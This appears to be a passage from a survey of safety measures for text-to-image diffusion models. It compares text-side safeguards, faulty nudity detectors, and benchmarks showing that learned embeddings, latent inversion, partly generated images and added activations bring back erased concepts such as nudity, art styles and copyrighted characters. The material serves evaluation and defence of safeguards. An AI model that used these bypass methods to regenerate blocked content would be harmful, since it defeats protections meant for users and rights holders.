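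Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, present STG, which needs no training. At each step it estimates the finished picture, scores that estimate for safety, and moves the text vectors c in the direction that improves the score:

c_new = c + ρ · ∇_c g(estimated picture)

where g is the safety score and ρ sets the size of the move. On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, the share of images judged safe rose from 8% to between 79% and 92%, depending on the settings. This took 45.4 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 8.23, or 22.8 at lower numerical precision. Results for violence on newer models were weaker: at the strictest setting reported, 68% to 77% of images from FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL were safe, up from 4% to 12%.

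### How hard the test prompts were

A safeguard can look strong against optimised prompts because nobody optimised them against that safeguard. In Hu and colleagues' test, only SneakyPrompt optimised its prompts directly against each edited model. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion used a substitute encoder and had no information about SafeText. SafeText scored lowest against SneakyPrompt, but that score, 98.4%, was only slightly below the other two. Overlap with the training data doesn't explain the high scores either, because SafeText did about as well on the three unsafe sets from other sources as on the one from Civitai.

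UnlearnDiffAtk also works on the edited model, so AdvUnlearn's 21.13% was harder to achieve than it looks next to SafeText's figures. Tan and colleagues took most of their optimised prompts from public collections, so their results give little evidence of how DTVI would perform against someone who studies it first.

Qi and colleagues separately tested SafeGuider against prompts optimised by someone who knows exactly how it works. The attack success rate rose from 0.46% to at most 1.84%. Changes that got a prompt past the classifier usually removed its unsafe meaning as well. The researchers also considered tampering with the vectors after the encoder, which can evade the classifier. They set this attack aside because no typed prompt would produce such vectors, but that reason holds only where typed prompts are the sole input.

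For harmless prompts, most of these studies use COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes. A false-alarm rate of 0.15% on these captions is little guide to the rate on requests for a medical illustration or a classical nude, where mistakes are more likely.

### How the detectors err

Most of these results depend on a program that detects nudity in images. Xiang and colleagues found that one such program, NudeNet, often flags images that contain none, including male torsos, armour, puppets, clothed people and images with a censor-like blur. When they tested their own method, VisualErase, against the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases. A stricter evaluator found no recognisable nudity in any of them.

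The stricter evaluator combines NudeNet's confidence with two questions put to LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge image safety. It counts only recognisable genitals, anus, bare buttocks and female breasts, and treats a heavily blurred body as a success for the safeguard. The two evaluators give very different pictures of the same safeguards:

| Share of cases judged to contain nudity | Ordinary prompts, NudeNet | Ordinary prompts, stricter evaluator | UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet | UnlearnDiffAtk, stricter evaluator |
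|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 94.1% | 35.6% | 100% | 39.8% |
| ESD | 21.2% | 2.5% | 76.1% | 5.6% |
| UCE | 24.6% | 0.0% | 78.9% | 7.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.5% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.7% |

The NudeNet figures for ESD and AdvUnlearn under UnlearnDiffAtk are close to the 73.24% and 21.13% that Zhang and colleagues reported, so a second laboratory has reproduced their result. But under the stricter evaluator, AdvUnlearn's failure rate drops from nearly 25% to under 1%. That evaluator also finds far less nudity in the unedited model's pictures, so part of the drop comes from its narrower definition of nudity. AdvUnlearn beats ESD and UCE under both evaluators, so its ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

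When Xiang and colleagues checked the stricter evaluator against 83 labelled images, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that contained nudity. They had used the same 83 images to set its thresholds, so it may do worse on new ones. The evaluator also favours their own method, which sometimes blurs bodies instead of clothing them.

*Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) also criticizes NudeNet, calling it "overly aggressive" and reporting that errors remained after its authors raised the detection threshold. In STG, Na and colleagues use NudeNet both to steer the picture away from nudity and to judge the result, so they also report results from a different classifier.

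Vision-language models can also misjudge images. On I2P's sexual prompts, the one Tan and colleagues used as a judge flagged more unsafe images after editing with ESD or SafeGen than before, which gave both methods negative scores. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and confirmed that 56% to 66% of the edited models' images were unsafe, depending on the method. They conclude that the failures are real, but the judge was wrong about the other 34% to 44%.

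NudeNet's false alarms could raise or lower SafeText's removal rate. A false alarm on an image made after the edit lowers the rate, while one on an image made before the edit raises it if the new image no longer triggers the detector.

### Why developers choose text-side control

Text-side safeguards take few resources to build and run. SafeText needs only prompts for its training, and SafeGuider added about 12 seconds on average to a generation that took 65. AdvUnlearn needs more compute. Its 1,000 training rounds take 79 seconds each, or about 22 hours in total on one workstation graphics card. A faster version trains in three to four hours, but the UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeds against it 28.87% of the time. Developers can also reuse some of these components in related models.

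SafeText's and SafeRedir's LPIPS scores suggest that the better methods do little harm to ordinary pictures. This matters commercially because most requests to an image generator are harmless. A classifier that runs before denoising can also refuse a prompt without using any computation to generate the picture.

Text is also the obvious place to start because these models take a typed description as their basic input. Hu and colleagues point out that regular users can trigger harmful images unintentionally, and Qi and colleagues mention careless wording as one cause. Such users won't fit an embedding or replace an encoder. Liu and colleagues designed SafeRedir for a more determined user, who can send any prompt to a deployed model but has no other access to it.

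## Benchmarks using learned embeddings and inverted images

People often want image generators to produce something that words can't specify, such as their own cat in a new scene or an old photograph with one detail changed. Textual inversion learns an embedding that acts as a new word for the cat, and latent inversion turns the photograph into a starting point for a new picture. Researchers also use both techniques to test safeguards with inputs derived from pictures instead of text. Most safeguards tested this way perform much worse than they do on prompts.

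### Textual inversion

The user supplies three to five pictures of a subject, such as a particular teapot. An optimiser then adjusts the vector for a made-up word until prompts like "a photo of" followed by that word lead the model to reproduce the pictures. The user can then put the word in any sentence, for example to ask for an oil painting of the teapot or a picture of it on a beach.

*An Image is Worth One Word* compares a single learned vector with detailed written captions. People wrote captions of up to 12 or up to 30 words, meant to let an artist recreate each object, and an image generator produced images from them. The images showed each object's most obvious features but missed finer ones, such as the teapot's colour pattern. The learned vector captured many of those details. A user can therefore specify a subject quite precisely without using its name or any other real word for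 it.

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) first showed that learned embeddings could bring back concepts that erasure methods had supposedly removed.

### Latent inversion

Latent inversion relies on a way of removing noise, called DDIM sampling, that involves no chance after the start. Each step estimates the finished picture, then mixes that estimate with the predicted noise in the proportions that the next step needs:

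estimate = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · e) / √a_t

x_next = √a_next · estimate + √(1 − a_next) · e

Here x_t is the current grid, e is the denoiser's noise prediction, and a_t measures how much of the grid is picture rather than noise, rising towards 1 as the picture forms. The starting noise and the prompt together determine the result.

Inversion uses the same two formulas in the other direction. It takes a_next from the noisier neighbouring step, so a finished picture gradually turns into a grid of noise. Running the model forwards from that grid gives back only roughly the same picture, because each inversion step needs the prediction for a noisier grid that hasn't been computed yet and uses the prediction for the current grid instead. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) used a version that refines each step to reduce this error.

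Inversion is useful for editing because the inverted noise keeps the layout of the original image. Someone can invert a photograph of a dog on a sofa, ask for a cat, and expect the sofa to stay where it was. Adding random noise to the photograph is simpler, but it may wipe out details the editor wanted to keep.

The inverted noise carries the whole picture, including any content that a safeguard is supposed to block. (For the same reason, a successful reconstruction may owe more to the supplied picture than to anything the edited model has retained.)

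### M-ErasureBench

Weng, Liao and colleagues built *M-ErasureBench* to compare prompts, learned embeddings and inverted images on the same edited models. They tested ESD, UCE and Receler by erasing ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Receler trains small added modules and hardens them against adversarial prompts.

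For each kind of object, the researchers used the unedited model to generate 150 pictures from simple prompts. They fitted an embedding to each picture and also inverted each picture to its starting noise. They then gave the embeddings and the noise to the edited models and ran an object detector, GroundingDINO, on the resulting pictures. The recovery rate is the share of those pictures in which the detector found the erased object.

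The five main scenarios are ordinary prompts, embeddings learned on the edited model, embeddings learned on the unedited model, images inverted on the edited model, and images inverted on the unedited model. The table also includes some variants.

| Input to the edited model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Optimised prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
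| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model from slightly noisy pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Picture inverted on the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Picture inverted on the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Picture inverted on the edited model, prompt naming the object | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
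| Picture inverted on the unedited model, prompt naming the object | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

The unedited model drew the requested object 96.1% of the time from ordinary prompts, so all three edits clearly work on prompts, though imperfectly. Automobiles were the hardest to erase and still appeared in 44% to 59% of pictures. Embeddings learned on the edited model undo nearly all the benefit of ESD and UCE. Receler does better, and its adversarial training seems partly responsible, since optimised prompts also gained nothing against it.

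Receler's average of 56.0% covers very different results. Its recovery rate for dogs rose from 2.0% with ordinary prompts to 92.0% with embeddings learned on the edited model. For birds, it rose from 2.7% to only 18.0%. The two edits would have seemed about equally good from the prompt results alone.

When the inversion runs on the edited model and the prompt is empty, all three methods fail more than 92% of the time. UCE's failure rate is almost the same whichever model does the inversion (94.9% against 95.2%), as expected if the edit barely changes the unconditional prediction. For ESD the rates differ widely (92.9% against 57.3%), which suggests that its unconditional prediction did change.

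Recovery fell to between 28% and 40% when the inversion ran on the unedited model and the prompt named the erased object. The object's name triggers the edit, which then pulls the picture away from the object. UCE is the exception, with 91.2% recovery when the inversion runs on the edited model, possibly because UCE turned the object's name into something close to an empty prompt, leaving guidance with almost nothing to amplify.

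Weng and colleagues also inverted the pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave the resulting noise to edited copies of version 1.4 with an empty prompt. Recovery was 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. The rates for ESD and Receler were higher than with noise from the unedited version 1.4, but UCE's fell from 95.2%, although the paper describes the rates as consistently higher. It suggests that the noise from version 1.5 lies outside the region in which the edit learned to suppress the object. This is plausible for ESD and Receler but doesn't explain UCE's drop. The test doesn't require an exact copy of the model that the safeguard's designer started from.

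The researchers measured the unedited model only with prompts, which makes the smaller differences in the benchmark harder to trust. Without the unedited model's results for embeddings and inverted images, it is hard to tell how much of a low recovery rate comes from the safeguard and how much from an imperfect embedding or inversion. The high rates are less open to this doubt, because in those cases the object did come back. The example pictures also came from Stable Diffusion itself, so they show things the original model could certainly draw, and real photographs might be harder to reproduce.

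The same paper proposes IRECE, an add-on that disturbs the part of the image where the object is forming and cuts the worst inversion results to between 35% and 55%.

### Why access to the edited model matters so much

The two kinds of embedding differ only in the model used to fit them. A search on the edited model will find a route that the edit left open, if the search can reach one. A search on the unedited model uses no information about the edit, so it does not favor vectors that would also work on the edited model.

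In the small UCE example, the edit redirected (1, 0, 0), but (0, 0, 1) still produced the unwanted output, (1, 0). A mixture of the two inputs is also a possible embedding.

| Candidate embedding | Output of the unedited model | Output of the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (½, 0, ½) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

On the unedited model, all three candidates fit perfectly, so the search could stop at any of them, including the one that the edit blocks. On the edited model, only (0, 0, 1) fits. An embedding from the unedited model therefore succeeds partly by luck, while one from the edited model succeeds whenever the search works and a route exists.

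This may also explain why slightly noisy example pictures raised ESD's recovery rate from 41.2% to 74.0%. Ordinary examples tend to produce a vector near the meaning of the object's usual name, where the edit is strongest. The noise shifts the vector, so it's more likely to land somewhere the edit didn't reach. Receler's rate barely changed, from 12.4% to 15.1%, so its protection seems to cover a wider area around the name.

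Inversion depends on access to the edited model for a separate reason. When the edited model does both the backward and forward runs, both use the same altered predictions, so most of the edit's effect cancels. This is probably why three quite different edits end up within about two percentage points of one another with an empty prompt. With noise from the unedited model, the effect doesn't cancel in this way, and the edited model may follow a different path from the same start. Rusanovsky and colleagues ran inversion on edited models from nine erasure methods, including AdvUnlearn, and the models reproduced supplied pictures of all six concepts tested. The researchers had full access to every model, which they list as a limitation.

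Weng and colleagues call such access "rarely realistic", but they have in mind a hosted model whose weights the user can't see. Anyone who downloads an edited open-weight model has full access to it. The 91.1% for ESD is therefore more relevant to a downloaded model, and the 41.2% to a hosted one that accepts embeddings.

### AdvUnlearn and other older methods

*M-ErasureBench* doesn't cover AdvUnlearn, which edits only the text encoder and did well on prompts. Xiang and colleagues included it in the comparison they published with VisualErase in October 2026. They ran seven tests on each edited model. Five use optimised prompts, one uses learned embeddings, and the last, TINA+, is an inversion test that uses no text. Xiang and several of the same colleagues developed TINA+.

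A picture counted as a recovery of Van Gogh's style only if a classifier with 129 categories ranked that style first. The nudity figures below come from the stricter evaluator, which requires recognisable anatomy. The prompt columns give the highest rate in any prompt test, and a dash means the comparison has no result for that method.

| Method | Van Gogh, prompts | Van Gogh, embeddings | Van Gogh, inversion | Nudity, prompts | Nudity, embeddings | Nudity, inversion |
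|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96% | 60% | 76% | 70.5% | 3.5% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 32% | 8% | 60% | 20.0% | 46.5% | 39.0% |
| UCE | – | – | – | 8.4% | 14.8% | 41.5% |
| MACE | 56% | 26% | 72% | 7.7% | 17.6% | 43.2% |
| RECE | 64% | 40% | 72% | 4.9% | 21.8% | 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 44% | 68% | 0.7% | 49.3% | 44.9% |
| SalUn | – | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 47.5% |

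AdvUnlearn let Van Gogh's style through at most 2% of the time with prompts, but 44% of the time with learned embeddings and 68% with inversion. The unedited model's rates were 60% with embeddings and 76% with inversion, so the edit prevented about a quarter of the recoveries with embeddings and about a tenth of those with inversion.

The inversion result is what one would expect from an edit that leaves the denoiser alone.

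The embedding result is more surprising, because AdvUnlearn's training searched for harmful vectors in the same space. That search limits how far a prompt may change. Textual inversion fits its vector to example pictures without such a limit, so it can reach vectors that the training never covered. My best guess is that this explains the result, but the comparison doesn't separate the possible causes.

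STEREO supports this explanation to some extent. It repeatedly erases a concept, then uses textual inversion to find an embedding that revives it and erases the concept again. Its recovery rates with learned embeddings are 4% for Van Gogh and 0.7% for nudity. Training against embeddings therefore seems to protect against them, as expected when the test closely resembles the training. It protects much less against inversion, where the rates are 46% and 47.5%. When Xiang and colleagues erased a celebrity's face, STEREO's recovery rate was 0% with prompts or embeddings and 94% with inversion, compared with 100% for inversion on the unedited model.

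SalUn also blocked learned embeddings for nudity, but its FID was again high, at 31.1. Neither embeddings nor inversion recovered Van Gogh's style or nudity from VisualErase, which trains the unconditional prediction as well as the prompted one.

None of the older methods made a clear difference to nudity under inversion. Their rates range from 39.0% to 47.5%, compared with 42.4% for the unedited model. That baseline makes the safeguards look slightly better than they are, because Xiang and colleagues counted a case as a recovery if either the ordinary prompt or the inversion produced nudity, and the unedited model often produces it from the prompt alone. NudeNet gives much higher rates for the same test: 100% for the unedited model, 92.4% for AdvUnlearn and 97.5% for STEREO. By either evaluator, the encoder edit that nearly eliminated nudity under prompts had little effect under inversion.

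### An odd baseline for nudity

The table says the unedited model produced nudity only 3.5% of the time with learned embeddings. This is hard to believe, because the rate for ordinary prompts, measured with the same evaluator, was 35.6%. If the table were correct, AdvUnlearn would have made the model 14 times as likely to produce nudity from a learned embedding.

The evaluator's strictness explains only part of this. On the same pictures, NudeNet found nudity in 32.4% of the unedited model's output and 76.8% of AdvUnlearn's, so the unedited model still scored lower when it should have scored higher. The most likely cause seems to be a poor embedding for the unedited model. If so, the edited models' figures would still show that the content comes back, in about half the cases for AdvUnlearn, but not how much the edit had reduced it.

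Saha and colleagues provide a more believable baseline. They used learned embeddings on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and AdvUnlearn with three concepts:

| Concept | Unedited model, embeddings | AdvUnlearn, embeddings | AdvUnlearn, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 84.9% | 67.7% | 2.2% |
| Van Gogh | 65.5% | 54.9% | 0.0% |
| Garbage truck | 97.1% | 91.3% | 0.0% |

Here the edit reduces recovery only slightly for all three concepts. *BARRIER* (2026), a paper on another erasure method, reports a similar 66.3% for AdvUnlearn on nudity, compared with 3.4% and 0% in two prompt tests. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because both papers borrow parts of their test design from STEREO.

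The exact rates vary between tests. With Van Gogh embeddings, ESD scored 27.2% in Saha and colleagues' test and 8% in Xiang and colleagues'. In both tests, ESD resisted the embeddings better than AdvUnlearn did, although AdvUnlearn was far better on optimised prompts. A ranking based on prompts therefore can't replace a test with embeddings.

Recovery also depends on the kind of concept. Garbage trucks returned in more than 90% of pictures for ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn, close to *M-ErasureBench*'s results for ESD and UCE on its ten objects. Van Gogh's style returned less often, partly because the style classifier recognises it in only about two thirds of the unedited model's pictures. But the classifier can't explain the whole difference, because ESD's recovery rate was 97% of the unedited model's for garbage trucks and 42% for Van Gogh.

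These results also bear on newer encoder edits. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the text encoder, in about five seconds, until a second network can no longer tell the vectors of nude prompts from those of matching clothed ones. Across three sets of adversarial prompts, nudity appeared in an average of 1.14% of pictures with TEA and 1.38% with AdvUnlearn. Farashah and colleagues conclude that erasing in the text encoder is more robust to adversarial attacks, but their tests use prompts. AdvUnlearn scored almost the same on those prompts, yet most of the nudity returned when Saha and colleagues gave it a learned embedding.

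## Tests of what an edited model can still draw

There are two possible reasons why the AdvUnlearn model drew garbage trucks again when researchers gave it a learned embedding. The edit may have cut the link between the words and the picture but left the model fully able to draw a garbage truck. Or the model may have lost much of that ability, and the embedding, which was fitted to pictures of garbage trucks, supplied enough information for it to draw one anyway. Both would produce the same picture, but in the first case the edit still needs to remove the model's ability to draw the truck, and in the second it may already have done most of what an edit can do.

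### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues describe two ways an edit can stop a model from drawing a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the guidance that steers a picture towards the concept. In destruction-based removal, it makes the concept less likely to appear even without guidance.

Bayes' rule separates the two. Apart from a constant,

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

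Here P(x) is the probability that the model draws image x when the prompt is empty, and P(c | x) measures how well the concept c describes that image. In the denoiser, the unconditional prediction represents P(x), and the difference between the prompted and unconditional predictions represents P(c | x). Avoidance changes P(c | x) and leaves P(x) mostly unchanged. Removal lowers P(x) for images of the concept, while the guidance still works.

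An invented example shows how each would appear in a model's output. With an empty prompt, the model draws a church 1% of the time and a castle 4% of the time. Someone then asks for a church.

| Picture | Share with an empty prompt | How well "church" fits | Unedited model, asked for a church | After avoidance | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 1% | 0.9 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| Castle | 4% | 0.01 | 4% | 4% | 81% |
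| Anything else | 95% | 0.0001 | 1% | 95% | 19% |

Both edits would pass a test that only counts churches, although the model fails to draw them for different reasons. In the avoidance column, the word "church" no longer affects the picture, so the model draws whatever it would have drawn without a prompt. In the removal column, the word still affects the picture, but the model can no longer draw churches, so it draws castles as the next best fit.

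*Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, looked for this difference by generating 25 images for each erased concept. Two methods, gradient ascent and task vectors, tended to produce one consistent replacement, which the paper calls a "memory sink". Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains the model to draw the concept more often, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. ESD-x and ESD-u gave more varied replacements. The researchers also fitted embeddings to the replacements on the original model and found that it could draw them consistently too, so the edits had redirected the prompt to something the model could already draw.

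ESD is hard to classify under this scheme. Its starting formula lowers the probability of the image itself, which is removal. But its training loss covers only prompted predictions, so avoidance is enough to satisfy it.

### What Lu and colleagues tested

For the later NeurIPS paper, Lu and colleagues tested seven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 13 concepts (ten objects and three art styles) and generated more than 100,000 images. Besides learned embeddings, they used four kinds of test:

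- **Masked image.** The edited model receives a picture of the concept with the middle hidden, and fills in the gap.
- **Half-made image.** The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finishes the picture.
- **Added noise.** The edited model gets an ordinary prompt, but the sampler mixes in extra random noise after each step, so the picture can drift further from its usual path.
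- **Classifier guidance.** A small separate network estimates how likely it is that the unfinished picture contains the concept, and each step moves the picture in the direction that raises the estimate.

The table shows the share of pictures in which the concept was recognisable. The figures come from an online summary of the paper by Lu and colleagues. The last column shows the same share for concepts that the edit was supposed to leave alone, so a high figure is good there. A dash means the summary has no figure.

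| Edit | Embedding | Half-made image (5 steps) | Added noise | Classifier | Classifier and noise | Masked image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | – | – | – | – | – | 70.4% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 68.2% | 71.7% |
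| Task vectors | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% | 66.8% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% | 63.8% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 61.7% | 52.2% |

With learned embeddings, the rates range from 71.2% for UCE to 0.6% for gradient ascent. ESD-u and ESD-x share an objective, but the rate for ESD-u is less than half that for ESD-x. Training the rest of the denoiser seems to have blocked many of the routes that remain after a change to cross-attention, with almost no extra damage to unrelated concepts.

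Gradient ascent did the most damage there. Models edited with it drew recognisable pictures of unrelated concepts only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for UCE, and STEREO was nearly as bad. Some of the resistance shown by gradient ascent and STEREO may come from the edited models being worse at drawing in general.

Classifier guidance fits the distinction between avoidance and removal most closely. At each step it changes the unfinished picture x to

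x_new = x + s · σ_t · ∇_x log P_clf(c | x)

where P_clf is the classifier's estimate, s sets the strength, and σ_t shrinks the push as the noise in the picture falls. The classifier replaces the factor P(c | x) from outside. In the church example, this would restore the fit column after avoidance, and churches would return to 95%. After removal it would do nothing, because any score multiplied by zero is still zero. The real rates were 45.6% for UCE and 47.8% for ESD-x, compared with 3.7% for gradient ascent.

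Task vectors don't fit neatly into either group. They blocked nearly all attempts to recover the concept with learned embeddings or unfinished images, but the concept returned 30.2% of the time with classifier guidance. STEREO looks close to removal in every test except the one that combines classifier guidance with noise, which raises the concept's return rate from 5.8% to 20.3%.

The half-made images show that a little visual help is enough to get past the weaker edits. After 5 of 50 steps, a picture is still mostly noise, though its rough layout has begun to form. The edited model then completed the remaining 45 steps with the ordinary prompt, and the concept still appeared in more than a third of the pictures from UCE, ESD-x and RECE.

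Rates on the masked images differ little between the edits, ranging from 61.7% to 69.1%. This is probably because much of the object remains visible around the gap, so a classifier that sees the whole picture can recognise it almost regardless of what the model fills in. Gradient ascent scored higher on masked pictures of the erased concept than on prompts for unrelated concepts (61.7% against 52.2%), which is hard to explain unless the visible part of the picture is usually enough to identify the object. The workshop paper reported a clearer gap, with gradient ascent and task vectors doing much worse than the other methods, but these later figures give little support for using the test to tell removal from avoidance.

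Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is good for UCE and ESD-x, since the concept returns in every test. It is less clear for ESD-u, which they also place in the avoidance group. They report that added noise could make ESD-u draw churches again when embeddings and optimised prompts failed, but its embedding result lies between the two groups.

### Adding the original model's activations

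Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested edited models from the inside. Their method, SAE-Audit, works on activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. It takes a pattern of activations that the original model produces for a concept, adds it to the edited model and checks whether the concept returns. The prompt and the weights stay the same. For cats, the procedure is roughly as follows:

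1. Generate pictures from pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. Keep the cases where the original model draws a cat when asked and the edited model doesn't.
2. Find the three places in the U-Net, out of 38, where the original model's activations respond most to the change from dog to cat.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder at each place on the original model's activations. This is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once (32 here).
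4. At each place, choose ten features that respond strongly and consistently to cats in the original model and much less in the edited one.
5. Add the original model's average response on those 30 features to the edited model at every denoising step.

The last step adds α · v to each set of activations h. The direction v is the same for every prompt, random seed and position in the picture. Shi and colleagues chose the strength α on one set of scenes and measured recovery on another. As a control, they assigned the same 30 values to randomly chosen features and added the resulting direction at the same strength.

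They applied this to six editing methods and 13 concepts. All the methods except ESD-u had changed only cross-attention weights. Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 had enough usable cases for a test. The table shows how often the concept returned for three of the methods.

| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
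| Truck | 100% | 96% | 79% | 62% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 18% | 92% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Monet | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% |
| Kirchner | 89% | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| ASICS logo | 78% | 9% | 0% | 27% |
| Stormtrooper | 100% | 78% | 50% | 35% |
| Spider-Man | 100% | 24% | 4% | 55% |

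The random patterns never brought a concept back more than 8% of the time in these three columns, so a disturbance of the same kind isn't enough to restore a concept. Shi and colleagues count a combination as recovered if it beats the random control by at least 20 percentage points and passes a statistical test. Across all six methods, 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity met both conditions. The exceptions were cats and fire hydrants under ESD-u.

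ESD-u resisted better than ESD-x for every concept except bicycles (100% for both) and Monet (zero for both). This agrees with the embedding results. It also makes sense because ESD-u changes many of the layers that process the added pattern, whereas ESD-x leaves those layers unchanged.

A high detection rate can mean that parts or textures of a concept returned, rather than a usable picture of it. In the pictures behind the 100% rate for bicycles, repeated bicycle frames displaced the person that the prompt had asked for. In other cases, the detector responded to cat fur when there was no cat.

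Most styles and copyrighted subjects came back rarely or not at all, and only 14 of 39 combinations met the standard. Seurat is the notable exception, but a check on two of the Seurat results found them sensitive to a competing "pointillism" label, so the detector may have responded more to dots of paint than to Seurat's particular style.

The weak results for styles are partly due to the test's limits. When Shi and colleagues skipped the feature selection and added the plain average difference in activations, styles returned in 37% of cases instead of 24%, and the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner reappeared. Someone who read only the table might have thought that ESD-u and UCE had removed Monet. Copyrighted subjects were harder to revive. The best of the methods compared averaged only 20%, against 94% for the original model.

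The table also makes the audit look more effective than it is. Shi and colleagues ran two versions with different rules for choosing the three places, and the table reports the better result for each entry. They had seen some of the test scenes before settling the design, and they call these results exploratory. In a fresh test on cats under UCE, with the direction fixed in advance, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures, or about 15%, compared with 76% in the table. It found none with random patterns. Human judges found cats more often. In a sample from the same combination, they saw a cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for the random control.

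They also ran a small test on a newer model, FLUX.1-schnell, from which another method had erased English springer spaniels. The detector accepted 11 of 48 pictures with the added pattern and 8 of 48 with a random one. That difference is too small to show that the audit works on this model.

### When the test itself supplies the concept

Nearly all of these tests give the edited model information about the concept that an ordinary prompt doesn't contain. An embedding fitted to pictures of garbage trucks describes what they look like, a partly generated image of a church already contains some of the church, and the inverted noise in tests like *M-ErasureBench* encodes a whole image of the concept. A model that had lost the concept of garbage trucks could still draw lorries, wheels and large metal boxes. With enough help it might combine them into a garbage truck, and the test result would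 wrongly suggest that the model had kept the concept.

The objection applies fully to SAE-Audit, because the pattern it adds comes from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that this pattern could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. They list several explanations they can't rule out, including that the edited model builds the concept from the supplied information.

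Several controls answer parts of the objection. The random patterns show that the content of the pattern matters, as does a comparison in which Shi and colleagues added another concept's pattern. Averaged over the 67 combinations, the right pattern succeeded 40% of the time, another concept's pattern 4% and a random pattern 2%. These results rule out only the explanation that disturbing the model is enough to recover the concept. They would look the same if the pattern contained everything needed to draw a cat.

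The pattern's limits give a better reason to think that the edited model contributes something. The pattern adds the same shift at every point in the picture, so it can't determine where the ears or legs go. When a whole cat appears in a new scene, the edited model must have arranged the parts. But the model can still draw dogs, and much of the arrangement may come from a general ability to draw furry animals.

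The model edited by gradient ascent is a partial control for the learned embeddings. If fitting an embedding could by itself put a concept into any model, it should have worked on this one too, but it worked 0.6% of the time. The control is partial because gradient ascent also damaged unrelated concepts. An embedding might fail because the church concept was removed, or because the model now responds poorly to all embeddings. Researchers could test this by fitting embeddings to unrelated concepts that the model can still draw from a prompt. If those embeddings worked and the one for the church didn't, this would be good evidence of removal.

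The added-noise test avoids the objection almost completely, since only the name in the prompt identifies the concept. The rates in this test were 21.9% for UCE and 30.7% for ESD-x, but Lu and colleagues allowed several attempts by searching over six noise strengths. When Shi and colleagues used a noise-based test with one attempt per case, the concept returned only 4% of the time on average, and 9% for objects. They used a different set of methods and a strict detector, which may explain some of the gap.

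Extra attempts can't help a model that is unable to draw a church, but they give the classifier more chances to mislabel an image as a church. Gradient ascent scored 2.7% with the same number of attempts, so such mistakes are probably rare. The noise results are therefore the best evidence that UCE and ESD-x leave some of the ability in place. The embedding results are much higher, but part of the difference may come from what the embedding itself supplied.

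### How likely is the starting noise?

Rusanovsky and colleagues examined the starting noise, the grid of numbers from which the model generates a picture. If an edited model can reproduce a picture of a church only from a grid unlike any it would receive in normal use, the reconstruction is weak evidence of what the model can draw. That objection doesn't apply if the grid is an ordinary one.

Normal starting noise consists of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, 16,384 of them in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The negative log likelihood of a grid z, which is higher for less likely grids, is

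NLL(z) = (k/2) · log(2π) + ½ · Σ z_i²

with k = 16,384. For random noise it comes out near 23,250. Rusanovsky and colleagues calculated it for noise inverted from pictures of the erased concept and from ordinary COCO photographs. They then compared how far each group was from random noise:

relative distance = (distance for the erased concept) / (distance for ordinary photographs)

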